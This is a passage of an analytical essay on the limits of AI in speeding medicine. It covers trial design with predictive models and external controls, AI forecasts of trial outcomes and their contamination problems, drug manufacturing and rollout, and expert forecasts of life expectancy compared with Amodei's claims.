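For two groups of equal size, the number of participants needed is approximately

N = 4 × (zα + zβ)² × σ² × (1 − R²) ÷ δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, δ is the benefit researchers want to detect, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model predicts. The z values are the same as in the event formula. Suppose an Alzheimer's trial follows each patient for 18 months, enrols 50 people a month and is designed to detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power.

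| Design | Participants | Enrolment | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised trial | 1,051 | 21 months | 18 months | 39 months |
| With predictions, R² = 0.15 | 893 | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| With predictions, R² = 0.5 | 526 | 10.5 months | 18 months | 28.5 months |
| Ideal external control arm | 263 | 5 months | 18 months | 23 months |

The second row is close to what the method has achieved. In a 2024 analysis of an Alzheimer's trial, Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie found that digital twins could have reduced the sample by 9% to 15%. Trials usually adjust for age and initial severity already, so a model helps only if it predicts variation that those measures don't. A higher R² would not shorten the 18 months, because the drug needs that long to produce a measurable difference.

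In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable opinion on PROCOVA for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory scale. The opinion does not cover outcomes like deaths and heart attacks, which cause many of the longest waits. The EMA could accept the method fairly easily because randomisation keeps the estimate of the treatment's benefit essentially unbiased, even if the model predicts badly and so adds no precision.

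That protection requires predictions made only from information available before treatment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested an OpenAI language model as the predictor in three case studies. In the first, the researchers could not rule out that the model's training data included the trial's results. Predictions that draw on those results can absorb part of the treatment's effect and so distort b. The second case study showed no gain in precision.

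### Replacing the control group

An external control arm reduces the number of patients a trial needs by more (last row of the table), because everyone in the new trial can take the drug. But the calculation is for a very large outside group that matches the trial's patients in every way that matters. Any mismatch can cause confounding, which made the early studies of hormones after menopause misleading.

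Suppose a cancer drug does nothing. Among patients fit enough to walk and work, 70% survive two years, compared with 30% of frailer patients. If 60% of the trial's patients are fit but only 30% of those in the hospital records used for comparison are, two-year survival will be 54% in the trial and 42% in the records, and the drug will appear to save 12 patients in 100. Researchers can correct for fitness if the hospitals recorded it, but they can't correct for differences the hospitals didn't record. Adding more records would make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

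Timing can also make the comparison misleading. If patients have to survive two months after a relapse to enter the trial, researchers must exclude anyone who died sooner from the control group.

Regulators have accepted external controls when the treatment's effect was large and the disease's untreated course was predictable. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a form of Batten disease, a genetic brain disorder that usually leaves young children unable to walk or talk within a few years. On a six-point scale of movement and language, treated children lost an average of 0.27 points in 48 weeks, compared with 2.12 points for 42 untreated children from earlier records. Differences in care or patient selection could hardly explain a gap that wide.

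The external comparison for blinatumomab, the leukaemia drug that the FDA reviewed in 75 days, is one of the few that can be checked against a later randomised trial. In the single-arm trial, 43% of patients had a remission, compared with 24% in a weighted sample of past patients. The randomised trial, published in 2017, found remission rates of 44% with blinatumomab and 25% in the control group. The definitions of remission differed slightly, but the external comparison had closely estimated the drug's benefit.

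The FDA refused to approve omburtamab, a treatment for a childhood nerve-cell cancer that has spread to the brain. Its maker, Y-mAbs, compared survival with that of children in a German registry, but the two groups had received different care. In October 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 16–0 that the company had not shown that the drug improved survival. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was also compared with registry data. Twelve treated boys had kept their ability to walk better than boys in European registries, but walking tests depend partly on effort and encouragement. In 2016 only three of thirteen advisers considered this substantial evidence that the drug worked. The FDA instead granted accelerated approval based on a small rise in the muscle protein dystrophin, used as a surrogate for clinical benefit.

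An external control arm therefore works best for the kind of drug Amodei hopes for, one whose effect is too large for confounding to explain. For a drug that slows dementia by 25%, a modest difference between the treated patients and the external controls could produce the whole apparent benefit.

### Forecasting whether a trial will succeed

Some companies now try to predict the results of trials. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes simulations that take a month or less. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials in July, and five of the first six were correct. It predicted success for the Moderna–Merck melanoma vaccine and for a pneumonia vaccine from Vaxcyte. It also foresaw a weak benefit from the heart drug Wainua, the first failed trial of a Novo Nordisk heart drug, and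 the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy that investors had expected to work.

The wrong prediction concerned pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. In a trial of 8,323 patients, the drug did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and related events (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Human genetics had long supported the idea that this particle causes heart disease, so the program made the same mistake as many experts. The company's co-founder told Reuters afterwards that "we got the mechanism wrong".

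On 3 December 2026 Biogen announced that its drug litifilimab had missed the main endpoint in two trials in the most common form of lupus, as BioinvestGPT had predicted. That brings BioinvestGPT's correct forecasts to seven out of eight, though two trials of one drug in one disease are hardly independent tests. Biogen also reported trends in the drug's favour and a higher response to placebo than in phase 2, so it is unclear whether the drug failed because it was "suboptimal" for these patients, as BioinvestGPT had argued.

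Seven correct predictions out of eight is only one more than someone would have got by predicting failure every time, if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure. Biogen's Diana Gallagher had warned Reuters that a program trained on past trials may tend to predict failure, because only two biologic drugs have won approval for lupus. If BioinvestGPT is right five times in six, and always predicting failure is right two times in three, it would take about 70 independent trials to have a 90% chance of demonstrating the difference.

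Other companies report successes that are hard to judge for similar reasons. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) summarises a preprint on VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. The simulation predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for heart attacks and related events. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports that the trial found 0.75, with 336 events on the drug and 443 on placebo. The team says it locked the model before the results came out, but the preprint appeared in August 2026 and the results had been public since November 2025. In 2017, a trial of evolocumab in 27,564 people with existing heart disease had also found a ratio of 0.80 for a similar outcome, so a guess that the drug would do about as well again would have been nearly as close as the simulation.

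Insilico told VentureBeat that its forecasting program, inClinico, had an 88% chance of ranking a successful phase 2 trial above an unsuccessful one. Insilico also said that a virtual share portfolio based on the program's dated predictions had gained 35% in nine months. Dated predictions are useful evidence, but share prices move for many reasons besides trial results.

Forecasting programs don't necessarily simulate a body. BioinvestGPT's developers say it does so using DNA data. Delphi, described in Formation Bio's *Introducing Delphi*, gathers evidence on a drug's mechanism, the relevant genetics and similar past trials, then scores each factor. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a team of AI agents that analysed 55,984 past trials to see how the cell types in which a drug's target is active relate to success and side effects. The system's developers call its output hypotheses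 that need further testing.

### What a fair test requires

A forecaster should file every prediction before anyone has published even partial results, and should not choose afterwards which ones to count. The predictions should include probabilities and effect sizes, because "success" covers both a cure and a barely detectable benefit. An independent judge should compare their accuracy with that of simple rules, such as assuming that a drug will do as well as the last one of its kind.

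Language models make the first condition harder to meet because their training data may already contain the answers. *DeepImagine* (2026) warns that earlier collections of trial questions probably include results that appeared in the models' training data. The problem extends well beyond medicine. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

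Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, describe a public contest designed around this problem. Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score only trials whose first results appear during the window. To find out when results first became public, the team checked 50 trials by hand, at two to four hours each, and found one possible leak, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

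The team also tested older models on trials with no public results before the end of August 2025, using a score in which guessing gets 50%. The best language-model system scored 74% at predicting whether a treatment would significantly beat its comparison, against 68% for a small neural network trained on facts such as the trial's phase and size. The neural network was better at predicting whether a trial would meet an endpoint, scoring 68% against 63%. Newer models may do better.

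Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on endpoint questions about an earlier set of trials and 58% on a later set. Its training data extended past the earlier set's cut-off date, and Wang and colleagues suspect that leaked results raised its score on that set. But GPT-5, which they do not flag as contaminated, fell from 78% to 58%, so the later questions may simply have been harder.

Even an imperfect forecasting program could reduce the number of failed trials. Yesil Science reports that in a retrospective test on 22 heart trials, the program behind the evolocumab forecast identified 89% of the successes, and 79% of the trials it predicted would succeed did so. If it did equally well on 100 ordinary phase 3 trials, of which 55 would succeed, it would predict success for 62, and 49 of those would succeed. Companies that ran only those 62 would avoid 32 failures but abandon six drugs that work. The patients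 and hospitals needed for the other 38 trials could then test other candidates.

BioinvestGPT predicts that Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib will fail in two phase 2 trials for bowel disease, with results due before the end of 2026. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters he didn't think AI was close to making definitive predictions.

### Models of whole cells

Forecasts for new kinds of drugs would be more useful if a program could work out from biology what a drug does inside a cell. In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford simulated the whole life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, by combining 28 smaller models and data from more than 900 publications. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours on a computer cluster, roughly as long as a real division takes. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that encode proteins, and nobody has measured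 most of them in that much detail.

Newer "virtual cells" therefore learn from data instead of relying on equations that biologists wrote. Developers train them on gene activity in millions of cells and use them to predict what happens when a gene is switched on or off. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven such models with simple rules. In one test, adding together the effects of switching on each of two genes alone predicted the effect of switching on both more accurately than any of the models did. For genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no model consistently did better than a simple linear formula or the average effect of altering other genes.

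The result depends partly on how researchers score the models. Altering one gene often changes the activity of only a few others, so a rule that predicts an average response can have a small total error while missing everything specific to that gene. Later in 2025, researchers at the company Shift Bioscience argued that several models do beat such rules on measures of how well they predict those specific changes. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but the tests involve cells in a dish over a few days. A model could pass them and still be unable to predict whether a patient's tumour will return in five years.

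### Learning what nobody has measured

Transformer argues that AI can't simulate the progression of a disease that nobody has fully recorded inside a living body. Biologists have no equations for the body comparable to those meteorologists have for the atmosphere, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell change. AlphaFold, often cited as a case of AI replacing slow experiments, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years working out. Transformer also gives the optimists' reply that superintelligent systems would need fewer measurements, could simulate the missing ones and would find patterns in forgotten data.

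Both sides are partly right, because a situation that nobody has measured may still combine processes that researchers have measured separately. This is why the diabetes simulator can test a pump program that nobody has ever used. A more capable AI could combine separate measurements much more widely, drawing on stored tissue, rare mutations and old trials.

More computing power does not help when a process leaves no trace in the existing data. Suppose one model of aging has damage building up steadily, and another has it speeding up sharply after ten years on a drug. Both could fit five years of data equally well. A cleverer scientist might find indirect evidence, perhaps in people born with a mutation that acts like the drug. That would narrow the possibilities, but pelacarsen also had genetic evidence of this kind.

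### When a simulation could replace a pivotal trial

Regulators already let calculations replace some trials when the question is narrow enough. In 2019 the European Commission approved giving the cancer drug Keytruda at 400 mg every six weeks instead of 200 mg every three weeks. Merck had used data from its existing trials to calculate blood levels under the new schedule, and had not run a trial to compare the two schedules. The FDA turned down the same request in February 2020, then granted accelerated approval that April, when it also had early data from patients on the new schedule. The question was narrow because doctors already knew that the drug worked and how its effect varied with the dose.

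To replace a trial of a new drug, a simulation would have to be no more likely than the trial to make an ineffective drug look beneficial. With the usual statistical threshold, this happens in about 2.5% of trials of ineffective drugs. By the 3/n rule, showing that the simulation's error rate is no higher would require about 120 ineffective drugs, all correctly identified in advance. At Chancellor's phase 3 failure rate of 45%, finding that many would mean following about 270 trials. This is feasible within a few years, since the two test sets that Wang and colleagues released contain 554 trials, though these include earlier phases.

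The 120 drugs would also have to resemble the new one. A perfect record on cholesterol drugs and vaccines would be poor evidence about the first treatment to stop Alzheimer's. The test should include many drugs with new mechanisms and report their results separately. The simulation would also need to predict the size of the benefit and the serious harms, including unintended effects like the rise in blood pressure caused by torcetrapib.

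If companies cancel every trial that a program predicts will fail, its forecasts could become harder to check, because nobody will discover which of those drugs would have worked. Francisco Beca of the simulation company QuantHealth suggested to Beasley that by 2027 to 2029 it may no longer be ethical to enrol patients in a trial that will probably fail. But someone would have to keep running a random sample of those trials to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

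## Making and delivering new treatments

Even if simulations replaced every trial, someone would still have to manufacture each approved treatment, pay for it, find the people who need it and persuade them to take it. Amodei writes that medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used". He also guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Several recent medicines work so well that their rollouts are a fair test of these claims.

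### Shortages of vaccines and weight-loss drugs

The COVID-19 vaccines had the fastest rollout to date. According to Our World in Data, health workers gave roughly 0.6 billion doses in the first quarter of 2021, 2.5 billion in the second, 3.2 billion in the third and 2.9 billion in the fourth.

Production was the main limit on COVID-19 vaccines at first. According to Innovations in Healthcare (2021), a batch of mRNA vaccine took about two months, while other types could take more than three, and a problem with one batch could cause months of delay. Pfizer's *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access* reports that the company cut its time per batch from 110 days to 60, expanded to 11 sites and made over 3 billion doses in 2021.

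By 21 October 2021, less than eleven months after Britain first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine, 49.6% of the world's people had received at least one dose, according to Moderna's *Global Vaccination* (2021). In low-income countries the share was about 3%, rising to about 8% at the end of 2021 and about a quarter a year later.

By then there were enough doses. The drug industry federation IFPMA put 2021 production at 11 billion and projected that the G7 and EU countries would have 1.4 billion to spare by March 2022, after giving boosters. Rich countries had signed contracts early, and India, a major supplier to poorer countries, had halted exports during its own epidemic. Amnesty International USA reports that AstraZeneca sent 70% of its 2.4 billion doses to lower-middle-income countries but only 1.7% to low-income ones, where about 9% of the world's people live. The World Economic Forum (2022)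 also attributed the remaining shortages more to distribution than to production capacity. Even so, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year.

Shortages of GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, lasted much longer. The FDA approved Novo Nordisk's Wegovy for weight loss in June 2021 and did not declare the shortage over until February 2025. A major bottleneck was filling injection pens under sterile conditions. In late 2021 a contractor in Belgium had to stop filling them after inspectors found problems. Novo Nordisk later paid $11 billion for three existing filling plants. In June 2024 it also announced a new plant in North Carolina, which it expected to complete between 2027 and 2029. Eli Lilly announced a site in Indiana in 2022 and planned to start production there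 in late 2026.

Use in the United States still grew quickly. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults taking these injections for weight loss rose from 5.8% in early 2024 to 12.4% in 2025. The obesity rate, calculated from self-reported height and weight, fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. If the drugs caused most of that fall, they improved public health measurably within about four years, despite shortages and high prices. The benefit may not last, because many people stop taking the drugs. In a study of about 125,000 American patients, Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of those without diabetes had stopped within a year.

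### A cure for hepatitis C that most patients have not had

Antivirals that cure hepatitis C with an 8-to-12-week course have been on the market since late 2013. Razavi, Waked and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023* that about 12.7 million people took them in the ten years to 2023, or 21% of the 62 million infected at the start of that period.

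Price was the first obstacle to treating hepatitis C with these drugs. Sofosbuvir, the first of them, cost $84,000 a course in the United States, and many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, at first paid only for patients whose livers were already badly scarred. *Changes in Use of Hepatitis C Direct-Acting Antivirals* reports that treatment in Medicaid rose more than fivefold between early 2015 and late 2019. States that had eased their restrictions treated more people, but treatment also grew in those that had not. Generic versions have since made the drugs far cheaper in many countries.

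Diagnosis is now the larger problem, because hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for decades. According to the World Health Organization's *Global hepatitis report 2026*, about 68 million people had hepatitis C at some point between 2015 and 2024. Doctors diagnosed 24 million of them and treated 13 million. About 44 million were therefore never diagnosed, four times as many as the 11 million who were diagnosed but not treated.

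A determined government can find infected people quickly. Egypt screened almost 50 million adults for hepatitis C in seven months in 2018 and 2019. It has treated 3.5 million people, more than a quarter of the world total, including 1.6 million in a single year. Few other countries have tried anything similar. Australia removed most restrictions on treatment in 2016 and treated 33,200 people that year, but only 5,200 in 2022. Part of that fall reflects success, because fewer infected people remained. But Razavi and colleagues warn that falling numbers may instead mean that programmes have already treated the people who were easiest to reach.

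WHO reports that hepatitis C killed about 240,000 people in 2024, only 12% fewer than in 2015. The slow decline is partly biological, because a badly scarred liver can still develop cancer after the virus has gone. But most infected people have not received antiviral drugs.

### CAR-T and its specialist centres

For CAR-T therapy, a doctor has to refer the patient to a specialist centre, which collects the patient's immune cells and sends them to a factory for engineering. The patient then waits for the engineered cells, has chemotherapy to make room for them and stays near the centre while staff watch for dangerous reactions.

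*The 2023 EBMT report on hematopoietic cell transplantation and cellular therapies*, a survey of centres mainly in Europe, shows the number of patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy rising every year, from 301 in 2018 to 1,134 in 2019, 1,875 in 2020, 2,524 in 2021, 3,205 in 2022 and 4,888 in 2023. The United States treated 6,343 patients in 2021, according to *European survey on CAR T-Cell analytical methods from apheresis to post-infusion immunomonitoring*. Yet *Advancing access to CAR T-cell therapy* reports that only about 25% of eligible patients ever receive the therapy. For the most common aggressive lymphoma, AJMC (2025) puts the share at 20%.

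In Italy in 2020, most eligible lymphoma patients who didn't receive CAR-T dropped out before the health system approved their treatment. *A SWOT‐Consensus for CAR‐T in Follicular Lymphoma* cites a study in which 110 patients, 37% of those eligible, received CAR-T after a median wait of 63 days. Almost 300 must therefore have been eligible. The health system approved 140, so more than 150 dropped out before approval and only 30 afterwards. Faster manufacturing could have helped some of the 30, but most of the others needed an earlier referral or approval. In the United States, two-thirds of eligible patients never got a referral, according to IQVIA's *The Path to CAR T–Cell Therapy*.

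Singh, Greulich and colleagues (2025) note in *Operationalizing Access for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T cell Therapies* that mortality rises with each month of waiting. They recommend removing duplicate requirements for certifying centres, and in June 2025 the FDA dropped its special certification rule for hospitals that give CAR-T. Cost is harder to fix. The American health-services company Optum reports an average of $480,000 to $546,000 per case. *Early-line immunotherapy in multiple myeloma* cites a study of fourteen large economies, where public health systems covered only 48% of FDA-approved uses, typically more than 18 months after approval.

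### Lenacapavir, a current test

Lenacapavir, a drug made by Gilead, is injected every six months to prevent HIV. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. Women assigned to daily preventive pills caught HIV about as often as researchers would have expected without any drug, mainly because few kept taking the pills.

The injection reached Africa unusually fast. The FDA approved it on 18 June 2025, and Gilead agreed that summer to supply the Global Fund, which pays for HIV programmes in poorer countries (AVAC, 2025). Eswatini received the first African supply in November, five months after the American approval, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. The first preventive pill was approved in the United States in 2012, but no African country approved it until more than three years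 later.

Expanding the programme has been slower. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) reports that eight African countries had started just over 11,000 people on lenacapavir by April 2026. By July the total was nearly 66,000 across nine countries, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*. Those countries had received only 14% of the doses planned for 2026. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses for the next injections of people who had already started, and Mozambique also ran short of supplies for the blood test that people need before starting.

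The Global Fund and the United States want to provide lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, to 3 million people by the end of 2028. Fewer than 20,000 people a month have started it recently, and the target requires about 100,000. UNAIDS (2026) says at least 20 million people will need some form of HIV-preventing drug by 2030. Supply should improve from 2027, when generic manufacturers plan to sell lenacapavir for about $40 a year, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000. But manufacturers need orders in advance, so AVAC's *PxWire Volume 16, Issue 2* urged buyers to order their 2027 doses by June 2026.

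### How factories differ

How quickly a company can expand production depends largely on the product. The times below are rough industry figures for building a new plant and getting it ready to make a product for sale.

| Medicine | How companies make it | How they make more | New plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | Chemical reactions | Larger vessels, or spare capacity at other chemical plants | 2–4 years |
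| Antibodies | Living cells in tanks of up to 25,000 litres | More tanks, or more antibody per litre | 3–5 years |
| Gene therapies delivered by viruses | Cultured cells produce viruses that carry the gene | Larger cultures, though yields are low and purification is difficult | 2–4 years |
| CAR-T | A separate batch from each patient's cells | More workstations and staff | 2–3 years |

Once the building is finished, the company still has to validate the manufacturing process, usually by making about three full-size batches in a row that meet every standard, and a regulator may inspect the site. The company also stores samples to learn how long the medicine keeps, though it can usually do this during the clinical trials.

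Making a batch of antibody takes weeks, partly because cells need time to multiply and produce it. Production starts from a frozen vial of perhaps 10 million cells, and a 15,000-litre tank needs about 10 trillion to begin. Reaching that number takes 20 doublings, or roughly three weeks. The cells then make antibody for about two weeks, and purification and testing take several more weeks.

Companies can expand antibody production quickly when they have plants available. In *The history and potential future of monoclonal antibody therapeutics development and manufacturing*, Kelley (2024) estimates that they made more than 30 tonnes of COVID-19 antibodies, using at least nine very large plants at one point. He puts the industry's total capacity at 80 to 100 tonnes a year, up from an earlier estimate of 25 tonnes for 2018.

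### An antibody for 50 million people

Suppose an antibody stopped Alzheimer's disease and 50 million people needed it. Lecanemab, an existing Alzheimer's antibody, has a standard starting dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight every two weeks. At that dose, a 70 kg person would need 18.2 g a year (0.7 g × 26), and 50 million people would need 910 tonnes a year. The table compares this with two smaller doses.

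| Yearly dose | Example | Needed for 50 million people | Compared with present capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | One preventive injection a year | 25 tonnes | about a quarter to a third |
| 3.6 g | The cholesterol drug evolocumab | 182 tonnes | about twice |
| 18.2 g | Lecanemab | 910 tonnes | 9 to 11 times |

The South Korean company Samsung Biologics opened a plant with 180,000 litres of tanks in April 2025, two years after construction began. If each tank ran 20 batches a year at 8 g per litre, and three-quarters of the antibody remained after purification, the plant would make about 22 tonnes a year. Supplying the Alzheimer's drug would take 42 such plants. At roughly $1.5 billion each, they would cost just over $60 billion. That is affordable for a treatment this valuable, but suppliers would struggle to provide tanks, filters and trained staff for 42 plants at once.

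Better use of existing plants could reduce that number. *The State of Outsourced Mammalian and Microbial Capacity* (Stanton, 2022) cites a forecast that mammalian cell tanks worldwide would hold 7.5 million litres by 2025. On the same assumptions, those tanks could make 900 tonnes, about ten times Kelley's figure. The gap probably exists because many plants have lower yields, stand idle between products or make other proteins. AI could help raise yields, but the tanks already supply other patients.

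The cost of the antibody might not be the main obstacle. Kelley thinks a very large plant could make antibodies for about $50 a gram, which comes to $910 per person a year. Delivery would be harder, because treating fifty million people with 26 infusions each would take 1.3 billion infusions a year. If one chair served six people a day for 250 days a year, clinics would need almost 870,000 chairs, plus nurses to give the infusions and scanners to check for brain swelling. Injections at home would remove much of this work, and an antibody ten times as potent would ease both the cost and the delivery problems.

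### What AI and robots could shorten

AI could design factories, choose high-yielding cells, spot a failing batch early and prepare documents for inspectors. Robots could help most with CAR-T therapy, where staff handle each patient's cells separately. The California company Cellares has built a machine that processes 16 patients' batches at once. This increases the number of patients who can be supplied, but each patient's cells still need days to grow unless developers change the method.

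Starting construction earlier could save more time than building faster. If a plant takes four years to build and phase 3 takes three, a company that starts building when phase 3 begins will have its plant one year after the trial ends, rather than four years after if it waits for the result. At present 45% of phase 3 programmes fail, so building early is an expensive gamble, especially if the plant cannot easily make something else. Reliable forecasts of trial results would reduce the risk.

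AI could also help to design treatments that are easier to deliver. Several companies are testing injections that turn immune cells into CAR-T cells inside the body, which would let one large batch serve many patients. The University of Liverpool is developing a single-injection cure for hepatitis C, which would let a clinic test and treat someone in one visit. WHO expects an application to regulators in 2028 if development succeeds. Software could also search medical records for people who should have a test or a referral, though many of the people who most need one have no medical records.

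### How far Amodei's claim holds

Amodei's claim fits medicines that patients ask for and health systems can easily give. His best evidence is childhood vaccination, which reaches more than four in five children worldwide each year, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. But a delivery system that works for one vaccine may not work for another. Babies should have their first hepatitis B dose within a day of birth, when many are at home or in clinics without the vaccine. In WHO's African region, only 17% of newborns received this dose in 2024, decades after the vaccine became available.

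Low prices do not guarantee treatment either. Pills that control hepatitis B cost less than $10 a month in many countries, but only 4.3% of the 240 million people with a chronic infection take them. Not everyone infected needs treatment, but WHO calculates that meeting its 2030 targets would require treating about 36%.

People may also refuse a treatment that is free and easy to get, though Amodei expects most resistance to fade. About 81% of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023, but less than a quarter of adults took the updated vaccine the following winter. Some of those who skipped it reasonably judged that they no longer needed it, so the low uptake is weak evidence about how people would respond to a cure for cancer.

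His guess for the poorest countries looks optimistic given this record. The first doses of a new drug can now arrive within months, as lenacapavir's did, and a middle-income country can treat millions of people within a few years, as Egypt did. But a decade after the hepatitis C cure became available, WHO estimates that doctors in its African region had diagnosed 12% of infected people and treated 2%.

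## Expert forecasts and population arithmetic

Many of the experts who forecast AI's effect on health see poverty and weak health systems as bigger obstacles than a shortage of treatments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, it asked the panel how long Americans will live and how many people will die of three major infections, depending on how fast AI advances. The median forecasts, published in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, are far more modest than the predictions of AI company leaders.

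### What the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes who answered an earlier survey on science and medicine. The 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,022 members of the public. None of the expert groups was for doctors or biologists, so the panel knows more about AI and economics than about clinical trials.

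In the 2026 survey, panelists gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The institute first described these scenarios in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but has not transformed society. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists answering for the rapid scenario therefore already assume much of what Amodei predicts about AI itself.

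| | Amodei's forecast | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Median expert, slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | About 150 years, within 5–10 years of powerful AI | US life expectancy of 95 in 2100 | 85 in 2100 |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it, in the same period | 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million deaths in 2050 |

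American life expectancy was 79 in 2023, about 13 years more than in 1946. Over the next 77 years, the median expert expects it to rise by 16 years with rapid AI progress and by 6 with slow progress. Even in the rapid scenario, it would rise only a little faster than it did from 1946 to 2023.

The two forecasts of length of life measure slightly different things, but this explains little of the gap between them. The panel predicted period life expectancy, the average age people would reach if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. This measure leaves out later improvements, so a child born in 2100 might well live beyond 95. Even so, if a treatment that halved the speed of aging arrived in 2036, someone who started it at 30 would be 94 in 2100, with roughly the death risk of a 62-year-old today. If most Americans took such a treatment, period life expectancy in 2100 would be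 far above 95.

The disagreement about infections is smaller. About 2.5 million people died of the three diseases in 2023, so the panel expects a fall of 80% by 2050 with rapid progress and 34% with slow progress. If deaths fell by the same percentage each year to reach the 80% figure, there would be about 1.15 million in 2036, slightly under half the 2023 total. That is not far from Amodei's guess that the poorest countries could get about half the benefits by then.

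Panelists' written reasons help explain the modest numbers. Many doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from these infections, because most of the deaths occur where health care is poor. Others thought AI could save lives there by reducing poverty. Many expected life expectancy to rise more for richer Americans than for poorer ones. Some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so life expectancy in the United States could rise without any new science.

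In the 2025 survey, the institute also asked what share of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert said 25%, the median superforecaster 45% and the median member of the public 15%. If AI had made most diseases curable by 2036, the share would probably be much higher than 25%. But the share depends on what counts as AI-discovered, and drugs that don't cure a disease can also sell very well.

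### How much weight the survey can bear

Experts disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to take at least 50% of those sales, and another quarter expected 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's early surveys to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

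The survey also gives no overall probability of the rapid scenario. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. It initially reported their answer, 23%, as the chance of the scenario by 2030, but corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A similar error about the pace of AI would matter less for the health forecasts made under the rapid scenario, because panelists had to assume fast progress. They may still have underestimated what the resulting systems would achieve in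 the seventy years after 2030, and nobody can check the life expectancy forecast until 2100.

Another group of forecasters was much more optimistic. *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth for both* (2019), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, concerns when a country will first reach a life expectancy of 100 years. By late 2024, 103 people had answered, and their median date was 2060. The forecast requires only one country to reach 100, and it could be a small, rich one. People also choose whether to answer, so the group may include more optimists.

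### How many years a cure for cancer would add

Demographers can calculate how life expectancy would change if a disease disappeared by setting deaths from it to zero at every age and leaving all other death rates unchanged. In *The price of curing cancer*, Gandjour (2021) found that eliminating all cancer deaths in Germany would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth. He cites estimates of 3.6 years for women and 4.1 for men in the Netherlands, and of 2 to 3 years in the United States. For Japan in 1995, *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* gives 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

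Eliminating cancer would raise average life expectancy only slightly because most people die of something else. About a quarter of Germans die of cancer. If each of them would otherwise have lived another 13 years, the average gain across the population is 0.25 × 13 = 3.25 years. A child cured of leukaemia might gain seventy years, but most people who die of cancer are old and would soon face heart disease, dementia or another fatal condition.

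The doubling of death rates every eight years, used earlier to estimate the length of an aging trial, gives a quick way to check such figures. Halving the risk of death at every age gives a 78-year-old the present risk of a 70-year-old, which adds about eight years of life. More generally, if a cure removes a fraction f of deaths at every age,

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f)).

According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, an American had a 22% chance of dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease.

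| Deaths removed at every age | Years gained |
|---|---|
| 22% (cancer) | 2.9 |
| 31% (heart disease) | 4.3 |
| 53% (both) | 8.7 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |

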